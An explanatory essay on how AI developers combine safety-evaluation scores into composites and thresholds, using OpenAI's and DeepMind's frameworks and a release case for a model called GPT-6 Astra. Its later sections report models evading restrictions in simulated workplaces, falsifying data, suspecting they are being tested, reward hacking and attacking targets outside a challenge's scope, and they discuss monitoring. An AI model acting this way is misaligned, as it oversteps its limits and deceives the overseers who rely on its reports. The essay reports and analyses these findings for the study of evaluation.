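In the 1960s the French mathematician Bernard Roy developed ELECTRE, a family of methods that compare options in a way similar to voting. One option outranks another if the measures on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, and if it is not drastically worse on any other measure. The second condition acts as a veto. The weights set how much each measure's vote counts, not how many points on one measure make up for a point lost on another, so a huge lead on one measure counts for no more than a small one. *Multi-criteria analysis*, the British government's manual, covers outranking methods in a separate section from the additive model.

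A is better on three of the four measures, so with equal weights it has 75% of the votes. If the developer requires 70% and sets the veto at a gap of 30 points, A has enough votes, but its 36-point deficit in monitoring triggers the veto. B has only 25% of the votes, so neither version outranks the other. This result may not help a manager who needs a quick decision, but it shows that the case needs judgement, which a total of 80 to 79 would not.

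| Rule | Version A | Version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 80.0 | 79.0 | A |
| Geometric mean of safety scores | 76.3 | 79.0 | B |
| Geometric mean of risk scores (lower is safer) | 12.3 | 21.0 | A |
| Lowest safety score | 43 | 78 | B |
| Lexicographic, biology first | 95 | 78 | A |
| Lexicographic, monitoring first | 43 | 79 | B |
| Outranking, with a 30-point veto | 75% of votes, vetoed | 25% of votes | Neither |

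When a veto compares two options, whether it blocks one depends on which others are available. If B had scored 60 for monitoring, the gap would have been 17 points and A would have outranked B while still scoring 43. A later version of Roy's method, ELECTRE TRI, avoids this by comparing each option with a fixed profile. Against a profile of 75 on every measure, A is 32 points short on monitoring and the veto blocks it, while B passes on all four.

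### Stated weights and real influence

Governments and universities have decades of experience with composite scores, because many organisations publish league tables. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that the weights in a sum set how much of a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, although people usually read them as showing how important each measure is.

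*Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) compares each measure's stated weight in an index with its real influence on the final score. It estimates that influence as the share of the variation in the score that would disappear, on average, if the measure were held fixed. In the six indices studied, which included the Human Development Index and two university league tables, a measure's influence was often very different from its weight. Sometimes the measures were correlated in such a way that no set of positive weights could give them the influence that the index's makers had announced.

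Part of the reason is that scores vary more on some measures than on others. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two unrelated measures, and models' scores typically vary by 2 points on one and 10 points on the other. The second then accounts for 10²/(10² + 2²), or 96%, of the variation in the total. This could easily happen with AI models, because nearly all the leading ones do well on some tests, so their scores on those tests differ little. It matters less when a developer compares one model with a fixed threshold, since the spread among other models doesn't change that model's total.

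Overlapping tests affect both uses. If the developer of versions A and B ran three very similar cyber tests instead of one and weighted all six results equally, A's lead would grow from 1 point to 4 (83.3 to 79.3). Monitoring's weight would fall from a quarter to a sixth without anyone having decided that it matters less. Developers tend to have many tests for the hazards that are easiest to test, so simple averages can favour models that do well on those.

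Rankings have a further weakness, which Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt describe in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024) by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. In elections, a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins, and the same can happen with models when a benchmark combines their ranks. Version A ranks first on three measures and second on monitoring, for an average rank of 1.25, while B's is 1.75. If we add three weaker models that score 70 on the first three measures and 60 on monitoring, A drops to fifth on monitoring and its average rank becomes 2. B's average stays at 1.75, so B now ranks ahead of A, although neither version's scores have changed.

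Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more the tests within a benchmark disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking shifted after trivial changes. This is a particular problem for safety scores, because a good set of safety tests covers largely unrelated hazards.

Changing the tests can matter even more than changing the models. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, revised its index of general capability in October, it added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, went from 3 points to 12. The larger figure may well be more accurate, since 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on. But someone relying on the 3-point gap in September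 could not have told from the number alone that different tests would change it so much.

### The price of each error

A safeguard can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that any single score for both errors builds in a judgment of how bad each one is and an assumed base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Permissive models score better when most of a benchmark's requests are harmless, and cautious models score better when most are harmful.

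Suppose a permissive model refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones, while a cautious model refuses 95% and answers 80%. If a fifth of the test requests are harmful, the permissive model is right 92% of the time and the cautious one 83%. If four fifths are harmful, the figures are 76% and 92%. The ranking reverses even though the models are the same, and the test's designers may have chosen the mix only because harmful requests were easier to write.

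If one request in 10,000 is harmful in real use, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. The cautious model answers 5 of these and the permissive model answers 30, but the cautious model also refuses about 180,000 more harmless requests. A developer should prefer the cautious model only if one harmful answer is at least as bad as about 7,200 needless refusals. That is surely true of help with a biological weapon but not of a rude joke, so one score covering both would be wrong about at least one of them.

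Reynolds accepts that a decision-maker can choose a base rate, a set of costs and a rule for a particular deployment, but regards that as a new use of the test that needs its own validation. A good total can also hide a specific failure. In the paper's small trial, the automated grader that agreed most often with the author's labels on task success, at 78%, never used the label "partial success", which applied to 11 of the 54 answers. The trial had only 18 test items and the author was the only human to label the answers, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. The argument about costs and base rates doesn't depend on the trial.

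Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, a composite score that measures the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones separately, so the proportion of harmful to harmless questions doesn't affect how much each rate counts. The index combines the two rates in a mean that gives more weight to refusals. The company explained that it combines them because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the highest score. It also limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out topics such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. These limits make a single weight much easier to defend.

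The type of mean still matters. With an arithmetic mean that put 60% of the weight on refusing harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score 60 out of 100, ahead of a model that refused half of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones. With a geometric mean, the model that refused everything would score zero.

### Comparing models and licensing a release

The Safety Index is meant to help people choose between models. A release decision is different, because all the available models might be too dangerous, or all of them safe enough. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. That comparison could also be true of a very dangerous model if its predecessor was slightly more dangerous.

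Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, shows how the two uses come apart. It covers 17 benchmarks and lists results for three recent models side by side:

| Result (lower is safer) | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse: chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse: same measure | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
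| Reward hacking: share of runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

Astra dominates Sol on these three measures, and Sol dominates Neon. Any weighted sum with positive weights would rank them in that order, so a customer who cares only about these hazards can trust a composite score but doesn't need one. The ranking does not show that Astra's chemical safeguards are good enough for release. If attempts to bypass them are independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who makes 50 attempts has about an even chance of getting past them at least once. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model would then reveal and what other protections are in place.

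The order is less clear across the whole tracker. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch, gives the results for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material a model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of being compromised over 15 different attacks, while OpenAI's models did best on reward hacking. A buyer does need weights here. A company whose agents read email all day should choose different weights from one that mainly wants code written.

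An overall average of the available results would also compare the models on different tests, because the tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. Some of the separate results are already composites. The reward hacking rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A developer deciding on a release would want to know which scenario that was.

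In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranked models and, separately, set a minimum standard that any model's safeguards should meet. It ranked four models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A model can fall short of the minimum standard whatever its rank. The standard is achievable because it consists entirely of defences that other developers already use, but it could still be too low for the next generation of models.

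### The case for composites

Any committee that chooses between versions A and B makes a trade-off, even if it never mentions a number. If its members give the other three measures equal weight and choose A, they have in effect given monitoring less than 27% of the weight. With a formula, they would have had to write that weight down, and a colleague who thought it too low could have objected.

Outsiders can object to the weights too, if the developer publishes them. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights for its capability index, which gives 10% to accuracy on one test of knowledge and 5% to avoiding made-up answers on the same test. Anyone who thinks avoiding made-up answers should count for more can change the weights and recalculate the result from the separate scores. They can't recalculate a verdict that a committee reached by discussion. A formula also keeps the weighting the same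 from the first model of a busy year to the last.

The developer can get these advantages without letting the total decide. It can publish the separate scores, calculate the total under many different weights, and see where the answer changes. For versions A and B, this would focus the committee on whether raising ease of monitoring from 43 to 79 outweighs B's lower scores on the other three measures. Staff could then investigate how much misconduct the monitors would miss at each level, which is easier to study than whether a total of 80 is better than a total of 79.

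## What do thresholds settle, and what do they leave open?

A threshold is a level set in advance that triggers a stated consequence when reached. Suppose the developer of versions A and B won't release any model that scores below 60 on any measure. It then rejects version A, which scored 43 for ease of monitoring, and passes version B, whose lowest score is 78. Version A also scored 95, 90 and 92, but the rule doesn't let high scores make up for a low one.

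The developer can apply this rule without agreeing on any weights, but it still has to agree on the floor of 60. With that floor, a model that scores 61 on all four measures would pass, while one that scores 95, 90, 92 and 59 would fail. With a floor of 40, versions A and B would both pass, and the developer would still have to choose between them, because a floor doesn't rank the models that pass.

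Most thresholds in safety frameworks have a milder consequence. When a model reaches one, the developer has to add safeguards and can then release the model if the safeguards are good enough, but someone still has to decide what "good enough" means.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on what a model can do from limits on how much risk it creates. A capability threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points.

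To get from one to the other, a developer needs assumptions about the world. Suppose 50 people a year seriously attempt such an attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Under the risk threshold, a model may then triple each person's chance. If 500 people a year attempt it, the model may raise each person's chance by only a fifth. The developer can test roughly how much a model helps people, but it can't use safety tests to find out how many people want to commit mass murder.

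Risk also depends on who can use the model. A model has the same capabilities whether it goes only to a hundred vetted laboratories or anyone can download it, but the risks are very different.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is only part of a risk threshold, because it gives a number of casualties and an amount of economic damage but no probability.

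### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI still uses named levels, while Anthropic has moved away from relying on fixed levels. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a beta. It covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI was to grade a model in each category from low to critical, both with and without safeguards, and record the grades on a scorecard. It could release the model only if every grade with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if every such grade was high or below.

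One bad category was enough to trigger these limits, so the worst grade in effect became the overall grade. In 2024, for example, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, which made it medium overall. A model with four medium grades would have received the same rating, although four medium risks are probably worse than one.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a simpler scale with two thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had no practical role in its work. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and gave AI self-improvement its own category.

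The more important change concerned safeguards. In 2023 a model with safeguards had to be graded medium, which OpenAI planned to check by running the same evaluations with the safeguards on. Under the 2025 version, the levels describe capability alone, and staff judge separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This has the advantage of keeping a model's capability distinct from the effect of its safeguards. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, called the standard for High "super vague" and said it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. That criticism is fair, though the earlier grades were not much firmer, since OpenAI itself had described them as speculative.

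Small changes in wording can also move a threshold a long way. In 2023 OpenAI counted a model as critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it changed this wording to "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning systems with strong defences against attack. A model reaches the newer threshold sooner, so OpenAI has to act sooner. Under both versions, a model also counts as critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

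Under the 2025 rule, if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt its further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it published the rule, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI may also adjust its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI could therefore require weaker safeguards for the same test results than it did a year earlier.

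### Google DeepMind's levels and the European Code

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. In the September 2025 version of the company's framework, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is a measure of risk, so this capability threshold includes a risk threshold. Anyone applying it must estimate how many people would misuse the help, which OpenAI's definition of High does not require.

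DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests, intended to give warning before a model reaches the level itself. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but after a closer look the company concluded that the model had not reached the level. Reaching an alert threshold therefore means that people must examine the model more closely and judge whether it has reached the level.

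The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a separate step for accepting risk. A signatory normally defines capability tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and goes ahead only if they are. DeepMind's "Risk Acceptance Determination" is a similar step.

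OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company carries out this step. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two of its three tiers closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Its definition of severe harm is much broader than the Preparedness Framework's and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Before release, OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail.

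One of OpenAI's safety margins is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever OpenAI cannot rule this out. This can matter a lot when tests are imprecise. Suppose a threshold is 80 and a test result could be off by 8 points in either direction. A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold acts only if the model scores at least 88, while a developer that acts unless it can rule this out acts if the model scores at least 72.

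Even with a margin, deciding whether the risk is acceptable takes judgement. OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. It also reviews the tiers category by category and states no method for working out the overall risk referred to in the Code.

### Several thresholds at once

A set of thresholds can stop too many safe models and still allow too much risk in total. Suppose a model has to meet ten thresholds, and each one wrongly stops a safe model 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, a safe model has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of meeting all ten, so the developer stops about 40% of its safe models.

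Suppose a developer accepts any hazard that has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a model has five hazards at 0.9% each. Every hazard is below the threshold, but if the hazards are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4.4%.

Both calculations assume independence, which is unlikely to hold exactly. The developer would lose 5% of its safe models if all ten gates wrongly stopped the same ones, and 50% if no two gates wrongly stopped the same one. The chance of at least one of the five catastrophes similarly ranges from 0.9% to 4.5%. At the low end, though, all five would happen together. Something like that could follow from a single cause, such as a jailbreak that works on every subject or the theft of the model.

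A developer that wants to keep the total risk from five independent hazards below 1% needs a ceiling of about 0.2% on each. If it uses ten independent gates and wants to stop only 5% of safe models, each gate can wrongly stop about 0.5% of them. Making the pass marks more lenient to reach that rate will let more dangerous models through. Better tests would avoid this, but they take time and money.

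In practice, a failed test usually leads to more investigation rather than an automatic stop. This means developers hold back fewer safe models, but it also gives staff a chance to explain away a real warning.

### Risk categories

Sorting risks into levels can also put them in the wrong order. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that rates each risk by combining categories for the harm's likelihood and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

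Suppose a matrix counts a harm as likely if its yearly chance is at least 10%, and as severe if it would kill at least 1,000 people. It rates a harm as low if neither applies, medium if only one does, and high if both do. A 9% yearly chance of 900 deaths is then low, and an 11% yearly chance of 100 deaths is medium. On average, the low-rated harm would kill 81 people a year, and the medium-rated harm would kill 11.

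Cox also calculated that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. The ratings can be worse than random when more likely harms tend to be milder. AI hazards fit this pattern fairly well, since fraud is more common but less severe than an engineered pandemic.

People who compare OpenAI's levels across categories face a problem similar to the one with matrices. A High rating in biology may not represent the same amount of risk as a High rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but this doesn't show that cyberattacks were the greater danger. Staff use the levels to decide which safeguards to build, but the levels are a poor guide to which hazard deserves the most money.

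### The distance between a threshold and its test

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices enough help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's automated tests instead measure how well the model itself answers questions about laboratory work. OpenAI ran four of these tests on Astra, each with an indicative threshold based on how well experts do.

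| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model trained to refuse may be able to answer the questions it refuses. On the multiple-choice test, Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, which was well below the threshold. Counting its refusals and partial answers added another 16, which put it well above.

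Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. But OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table may have become too easy and is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. The decision therefore can't rest on a count of tests, and OpenAI also drew on testers' attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluations and earlier laboratory studies. It said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

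The tests for Critical match its wording even less closely. One way for a model to reach Critical in biology is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, but OpenAI's four current tests ask the model to predict experimental results, such as which mutations will appear as bacteria-infecting viruses evolve. Astra fell short of all four indicative thresholds. OpenAI acknowledged that three of them were difficult to choose, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set them. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model could infer the number of right answers from the name of a setting.

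In the self-improvement category, a model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test consists of 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was still below the indicative threshold, though someone who had read only the definition might well have guessed it was above.

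A randomised trial can get much closer to the wording of the biology threshold. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Some had help from AI models available in mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, which was not a significant difference. Yet in June 2025 OpenAI was already preparing stronger safeguards because its models were approaching High in biology.

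The trial does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to prepare. Those percentages represent about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.6.

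The models in the trial are also much weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about Astra, which came out about a year later. It is better evidence for the general point that a model can do well on laboratory questions without helping a novice much in the laboratory. Ideally, a developer would run such a trial before every release, but trials take months and new models come out more often than that. So the evidence that best matches the wording will usually be about an older model.

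### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results that could be seen as promising or alarming. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

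The 2025 rule called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI halted some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. The new monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

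These steps required sacrifices, but the threshold was not the only reason for them. OpenAI also cited the incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further to cover safeguards across both training and release.

By September 1, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's experts had directed Astra to attack a web browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They supervised but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It broke into the hardened kernel within 12 hours.

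Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so a stricter reader could have concluded that Astra fell short. OpenAI's reading was safer, because if it was wrong, the result would be extra safeguards and delay.

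OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI tested Astra on requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with the safeguards for vetted defenders.

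The threshold required OpenAI to build and test these safeguards, but the company's leadership still had to judge whether they were sufficient for a public launch. Advised by an internal safety group, it decided that they were. The company described the safeguards at length but did not give a figure for the remaining risk.

The Critical designation also left unresolved a trade-off between Astra's other results. Astra was much harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one set of jailbreaks aimed at the most severe biological risks, it refused 98.2% of requests, compared with 10.3% for Sol, although attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. Its own behaviour also improved. When Astra met a warning or restriction in a simulated workplace, it tried to get around the obstacle in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol, but its results on monitoring tests worsened.

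The 2025 framework has no threshold for how easy a model is to monitor. It lists the ability to undermine safeguards as a research topic, and requires only that the argument for a model's safeguards remain sound despite any such ability. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the results itself. It said it was confident in releasing Astra because the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It let better behaviour compensate for Astra being harder to monitor, much as a developer choosing version A over version B would.

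Two evaluations gave reason to be cautious about that exchange. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one simulated task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days to examine it. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges that were very hard to solve by legitimate means. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

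OpenAI has since committed to something like a floor. It wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not say what the limit was, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

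## Do formulas combine evidence better than experts?

OpenAI's leaders used their own judgement to decide that GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour made up for its being harder to monitor. Psychologists have spent 70 years testing whether people or formulas do this kind of weighing better. Mechanical combination uses a fixed rule to turn the evidence into a prediction, while holistic combination relies on people to form an overall view of the evidence. A fair test gives both methods the same information about the same cases, then compares their predictions with what happened.

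### The record in psychology, hiring and admissions

The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote the first major review of this question, a 1954 book that covered about 20 studies. Formulas did at least as well as experts in every study, after a correction to the scoring of one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, found that the conclusion had held up extremely well.

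*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, so formulas were rarely much worse than experts but often only about as accurate.

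*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found a larger gap across 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. The experts had all the information the formula used, and often more. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

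| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Neither method is very accurate. If predictions and performance are normally distributed, a method with a correlation of 0.44 picks the better of two random candidates about 65% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.28 does so about 59% of the time. Formulas can also look better than they are when researchers test them on the same people they used to fit the weights. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though experts still did not outperform it. Before any correction, experts did better in only one of the 25 comparisons, a 1964 study of 38 students.

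### Inconsistent weights

Experts do worse than formulas largely because they weigh the same evidence differently from one occasion to the next. A reviewer might treat a monitoring score of 60 as a serious problem just after an incident that monitors missed, and as a minor one three months later. Psychologists measure this inconsistency by fitting a formula to a person's past judgements and checking how closely the judgements match it.

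They often use the lens model, which splits an expert's accuracy into parts. If the expert has no valid insight beyond a weighted sum of the evidence, then

expert's accuracy = best formula's accuracy × quality of the expert's usual weights × consistency

All four quantities are correlations. If the best formula reaches 0.50, the expert's usual weights score 0.9 for quality, and consistency is 0.7, the expert's accuracy is about 0.32. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.45 with the same weights. The full equation has another term for insights that the formula leaves out, but Kuncel and colleagues report that studies typically find it to be zero or very small.

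A formula that imitates an expert can predict better than the expert. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 29 clinical psychologists used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Formulas built from the psychologists' own judgements were more accurate than 26 of the psychologists.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, measured how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of predictions, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared those overall ratings with weighted sums of the seven. In one simulation, they applied the same random positive weights to every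 candidate, and in another, they drew new random weights for each candidate. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times and checked the results against supervisors' ratings of job performance.

| Correlation with job performance | Financial company | Food retailer, 1980–88 | Food retailer, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
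| One set of random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A single set of random weights beat the experts in 77% of runs at the financial company and in every run at the retailer. The retailer's experts did about as well as if they had drawn new weights at random for each candidate. But each dataset pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 assessors, and Yu and Kuncel did not have enough ratings from each assessor to study them individually. Differences between assessors may therefore explain part of why the experts did worse. A developer has the same problem if different people review each model.

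### Why equal weights do well

Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if it is a weighted sum whose weights best fit known outcomes. An "improper" model's weights are chosen some other way, such as by intuition, at random, or by making them all equal. In all five studies Dawes tabulated, equal weights predicted better than the average judge. In one, students predicted the grades of psychology students at the University of Illinois. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with an average of 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights. Weights fitted to some of the data and tested on the rest reached 0.57.

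Different weights often produce very similar rankings. Suppose two measures, *X* and *Y*, have the same spread, and one committee scores models by *X* + 2*Y* while another uses 2*X* + *Y*. The committees disagree about which measure matters more, but their totals have a correlation of 0.80 if the measures are uncorrelated, and 0.93 if the measures have a correlation of 0.5.

Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes estimates that they need at least 15 to 20 cases per measure before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. A developer with ten measures would need to know the outcomes of at least 150 to 200 releases.

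Equal weights work only if the measures are on comparable scales and people know whether a higher score on each is good or bad. They are less dependable when the measures are negatively correlated. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of −0.5, the two committees' totals have a correlation of only 0.50. This is partly why the choice between versions A and B, which were almost tied, depended so much on the weight given to monitoring. Most pairs of candidates in a hiring study are further apart, so changing the weights alters few rankings.

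A sum can do well even when the true relationship involves multiplication. In one of Dawes' five studies, experimenters assigned each ellipse a value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products. An equal-weight sum of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the judges. A sum with a high correlation can still be badly wrong in unusual cases, such as a model that has the knowledge to give every dangerous answer but never gives one.

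Dawes believed that people are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did. The equivalent for a model release would be to have experts design the tests and read the transcripts, then use a formula to combine their findings.

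### The broken leg

Meehl described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. A "broken-leg" fact is rare and decisive, and the formula doesn't include it.

Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot such facts, but give two reasons why this doesn't make them more accurate than formulas overall. The facts are rare by definition, and people tend to see them where they don't exist, because a warning sign is easy to turn into a convincing story. If an expert overrides a formula ten times and is right twice, the formula alone would have made fewer mistakes.

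In release decisions, though, some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a formula clears 100 models, two of which have a dangerous flaw that its tests don't measure. Reviewers with a veto stop both, but also stop ten sound models. This lowers the share of correct decisions from 98% to 90%, but it is worthwhile if one dangerous release is worse than five needless delays. This argument supports overruling the formula only to stop a release. Reviewers should need much stronger evidence to release a model the formula would have stopped, because a mistake could do far more harm.

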